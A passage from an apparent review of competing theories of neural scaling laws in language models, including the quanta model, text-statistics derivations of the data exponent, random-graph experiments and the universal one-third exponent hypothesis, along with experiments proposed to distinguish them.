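Michaud and his colleagues think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. For most tokens, they saw the loss improve at several model sizes instead of dropping once. They explain this by supposing that most tokens depend on several discrete units, or quanta, but this explanation makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve.

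Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for these steps in more than 110 training runs, with up to 6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The loss on an individual token in its context typically stayed high, dropped sharply and then levelled off, and the drop came at about the same time in runs with different random seeds. They call the middle of the drop the token's learning time. The number of tokens with a learning time of t fell roughly as a power law in t. If it falls as 1/t^(1+α), the share of tokens still unlearned at time t falls as 1/t^α, and so does the average loss.

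This is good evidence that a smooth loss curve can hide many sudden changes. It is weaker evidence about their cause, because the team took the learning times from the same loss curves that it then reconstructed. The fitted curve also allows only one drop per token, so several small improvements would appear as one larger one. To explain the exponent, a theory would have to predict the learning times from the text. The measured times can still help speed up training. When the team gave more weight to passages with many tokens due to be learned in the next stretch of training, the validation loss fell 11 percent faster.

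### An older account based on dimension

Before the quanta model, Sharma and Kaplan related the exponent to the number of dimensions in which the data varies. If inputs vary in d independent directions, covering them twice as finely takes about 2^d times as many parameters, so the error falls as a power of N with an exponent proportional to 1/d. Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to the amount of data. The argument suits data that varies continuously, such as images. Barkeshli and colleagues doubt that it applies to text, because sequences of separate tokens have no obvious continuous surface to cover.

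### Predicting an exponent from two statistics of text

In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues calculate the exponent for data from two properties of a text. One is how quickly the uncertainty about the next token falls as the reader sees more of the preceding text. If H_n is the entropy of the next token given the previous n, they find that

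H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^−γ

The other is how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. Some pairs of tokens occur n places apart more often than they would by chance, and this effect weakens roughly as n^−β.

A network has to learn these correlations from a finite sample. With D tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√D. A correlation over distance n is detectable only if it is stronger than that, so the longest useful distance, n*, satisfies

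(n*)^−β ∝ D^(−1/2), which gives n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

Suppose the network makes nearly perfect use of everything within this distance. Its remaining reducible loss is then the uncertainty that a longer context would have removed, H_n* − H_∞, and this is proportional to (n*)^−γ. Substituting for n* gives

L − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

The team measured γ and β for TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

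| Text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

Training on ten times as much TinyStories text should let a network use contexts 3.7 times as long and should cut the reducible loss by 35 percent.

They then trained Transformers on increasing amounts of each text. The fitted exponent agreed with the prediction, within the errors, over all eight points of the learning curve on WikiText and over up to ten of the first twelve on TinyStories. They also measured the loss separately for predictions from n preceding tokens, with n = 1, 2, and so on. After they divided the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplied the loss by n^γ, the curves for different n nearly coincided. This is a stricter test than matching a single slope, because the same two constants have to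 align all the curves.

The formula has no free parameters, in the sense that the team adjusted nothing to match the learning curves, but they did have to choose how to measure the two statistics. Nobody can count all the contexts of twenty tokens in a text, so the team estimated γ from the losses of well-trained models. Several architectures, including two that are not Transformers, gave consistent values, so γ seems to be a property of the text. For β in WikiText, the team used only distances up to about 32 tokens, because the correlations decay at a different rate beyond that. The theory therefore implies that the exponent of 0.141 should change once a dataset is large enough for a network to learn from longer distances.

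Two texts are also a small sample. The predictions for them differ by 0.044, with a standard error of about 0.028. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the formula gives roughly the right exponent, but only weak evidence that it predicts how the exponent differs between texts.

The theory covers training limited only by data, and does not predict the exponent for parameters or any coefficients. It also assumes that the network quickly learns to use the context within its reach. The team checked this assumption on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens and expects it to fail for shallow networks. In these experiments the useful context was a few tens of tokens long, while large models train on trillions of tokens and process more than 100,000 at once.

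*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts one step further back, from Zipf's law, a power law for how often words occur. It derives how the number of different words grows with the length of a text, then how the text's entropy grows, and finally a scaling law. Each step needs its own assumption, and the paper leaves open why the entropy of language grows in this way.

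### Power laws from data that has none

Barkeshli and his colleagues tested whether the data needs to contain a power law. They built a random graph of 8,192 points, each linked to about 13 others. A program followed randomly chosen links from point to point, and the sequence of points served as training text. All the points occurred about equally often, and the correlation between steps decayed exponentially with the distance between them, so the data contained no power law.

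The loss of two-layer Transformers trained on these sequences still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves fitted worse, with squared errors about 7 times as large for parameters and 24 times as large for data.

The loss can therefore follow a power law without a power law in the data, at least for networks of this size. Even a program that simply counted how often each point followed each other point would have an excess loss proportional to 1/D, because chance errors average out as the counts grow. The Transformers learned more slowly, with an exponent of 0.75 that the averaging argument doesn't explain.

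The team then moved step by step from simple sequences to real text. The simplest sequences came from a bigram model, which chooses each token using only the one before it. Others came from small Transformers trained on web text. As a rough measure of complexity, the team estimated the entropy of each kind of sequence, which is lower when the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict.

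| Training sequences | Estimated entropy (nats per token) | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model of web text | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Output of a one-layer Transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Output of a two-layer Transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 3.18 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The exponent for parameters fell by half as the sequences became more like language, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. Most of the drop came in the first step, and the parameter exponent barely changed between the two-layer Transformer's output and real web text. The training procedure had a larger effect than the switch from that output to web text. All four rows use maximal update parameterization, and with standard settings the parameter exponent for web text was about 0.35.

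These results don't refute the formula γ/(2β). In a random walk, only the current point affects the next one, so a longer context doesn't help predict it and γ has no meaning. All the reducible loss comes from imperfect use of a single token, which is the part that Cagnetta and his colleagues assume shrinks quickly. The random graph is harder to reconcile with the quanta model. If each quantum is one point's list of neighbours, all the quanta are used about equally often, and the network should learn them at about the same time.

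### The case for fixed exponents

Liu and Gore go further and argue that the exponents are the same for nearly all current language models, whatever text they are trained on. They base this hypothesis on separate results for training time, width and depth.

The result for time comes from *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A language model gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. To give one token a probability near 1, the model needs large differences between scores. As the typical difference, s, grows, most predictions become nearly perfect, but the probability stays split wherever the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied. The share of such cases and the reducible loss both fall as 1/s.

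Training changes s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss. The slope of 1/s is −1/s², so

ds/dt ∝ 1/s², which gives s³ ∝ t

The differences therefore grow as t^(1/3), and the reducible loss falls as t^(−1/3). The argument requires the correct predictions to be sharply peaked, but it doesn't require a power law in the data. It holds only while s is large but still well below its final value.

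For width, the argument is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. The features then interfere with each other, and the resulting loss falls as 1/m, where m is the width. For depth, Liu and Gore argue that many layers do similar work and average out each other's errors, so this part of the loss falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. The number of parameters is about 12m²ℓ. If width and depth grow in proportion, both grow as the cube root of N, so the loss from limited size falls as N^(−1/3). In a single pass through the text, training time is roughly proportional to D, and the full law is

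L = E + c_N / N^(1/3) + c_D / D^(1/3)

With the best split of compute, the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6).

The re-estimated Chinchilla formula agrees quite well with this prediction. Its exponents for parameters and data are both within two standard errors of one third, and its exponent for compute is 0.178, compared with a predicted 0.167. When Liu and Gore fitted the training-time exponent for four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. Many of their other plots are weaker support because Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and left out runs with too little training.

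The evidence on width is mixed. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found an exponent near 1 in a simplified network with strong superposition, over a wide range of feature frequencies. When superposition was weak, the exponent depended on how often features occurred in the data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for published language models, but warns that this figure doesn't identify the mechanism behind the loss. It recommends checking whether interference between features also predicts how the loss responds to changes in width or in the features' frequencies.

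The original derivation attributed the one-third law to the output layer. In September 2026, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, measured the scores inside Pythia and found that those in the output layer did not grow as t^(1/3) late in training, while those in some attention heads did. Attention also uses softmax, and they showed in a simplified network that any softmax with a sharply peaked target can produce the same exponent. The prediction of one third still held, but the explanation now involved attention instead of the output layer, so the matching exponent had been poor evidence for the original mechanism.

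### Experiments that could separate the accounts

None of these derivations covers a complete language model. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, notes that rigorous scaling theories exist for shallow networks but not for Transformers or attention. It also reports that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on architectural details, which Liu and Gore's hypothesis would not predict.

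The theories disagree most clearly about whether the exponent depends on the training text. Cagnetta and his colleagues predict exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 that vary with the text, while Liu and Gore predict one third for any text. Liu and Gore suggest that both could be right at different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, and the exponent depends on the text. Later the predictions become peaked, and the exponent becomes one third. This is plausible, but it could explain almost any exponent in between unless the theory also specifies when the change happens. In the simplified network, the change happens roughly when the spread of the scores reaches √(2 ln V), where V is the vocabulary size, or about 4.7 for 50,000 tokens.

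To test this, researchers could train the same network on several texts with clearly different values of γ/(2β) and follow each run well past the threshold. The slopes should stay different and in the predicted order if the text sets the exponent, but all approach one third if the universality hypothesis is right. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found hints of similar exponents across six datasets, but they did not measure γ and β, so their study can't show whether the text statistics would have predicted that similarity.

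The runs would have to cover a wide range of data, because an unknown floor makes the exponent hard to identify. Suppose the reducible loss starts at 2 nats and falls with an exponent of 0.141. A curve with an exponent of one third and a higher floor can match it at both ends of a tenfold increase in data and differ by only 0.03 nats in the middle. Over a hundredfold increase, the difference is 0.10 nats, which is easy to detect. Synthetic text would also help, because researchers can calculate its entropy and vary γ and β independently.

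Repeating text also tests these theories. Cagnetta and his colleagues attribute the limit to the number of distinct tokens, because rereading a sample doesn't make its correlations less noisy. Liu and Gore think that pre-training is limited mainly by the number of steps, so repeating varied text should work nearly as well as adding more. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, repeated text worked nearly as well as new text for the first few passes, which fits Liu and Gore's view, but added little after many passes, which fits the view of Cagnetta and his colleagues.

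*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) points out that too little data, too small a network and unfinished training can all produce similar learning curves. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to vary distinct tokens, model size and training steps separately. If the reducible loss keeps falling as the cube root of the number of steps when the distinct text is cut to a tenth, the training process is the limit. If the loss levels off sooner, at a point that shifts with the amount of distinct text as γ/(2β) predicts, there is too little text.
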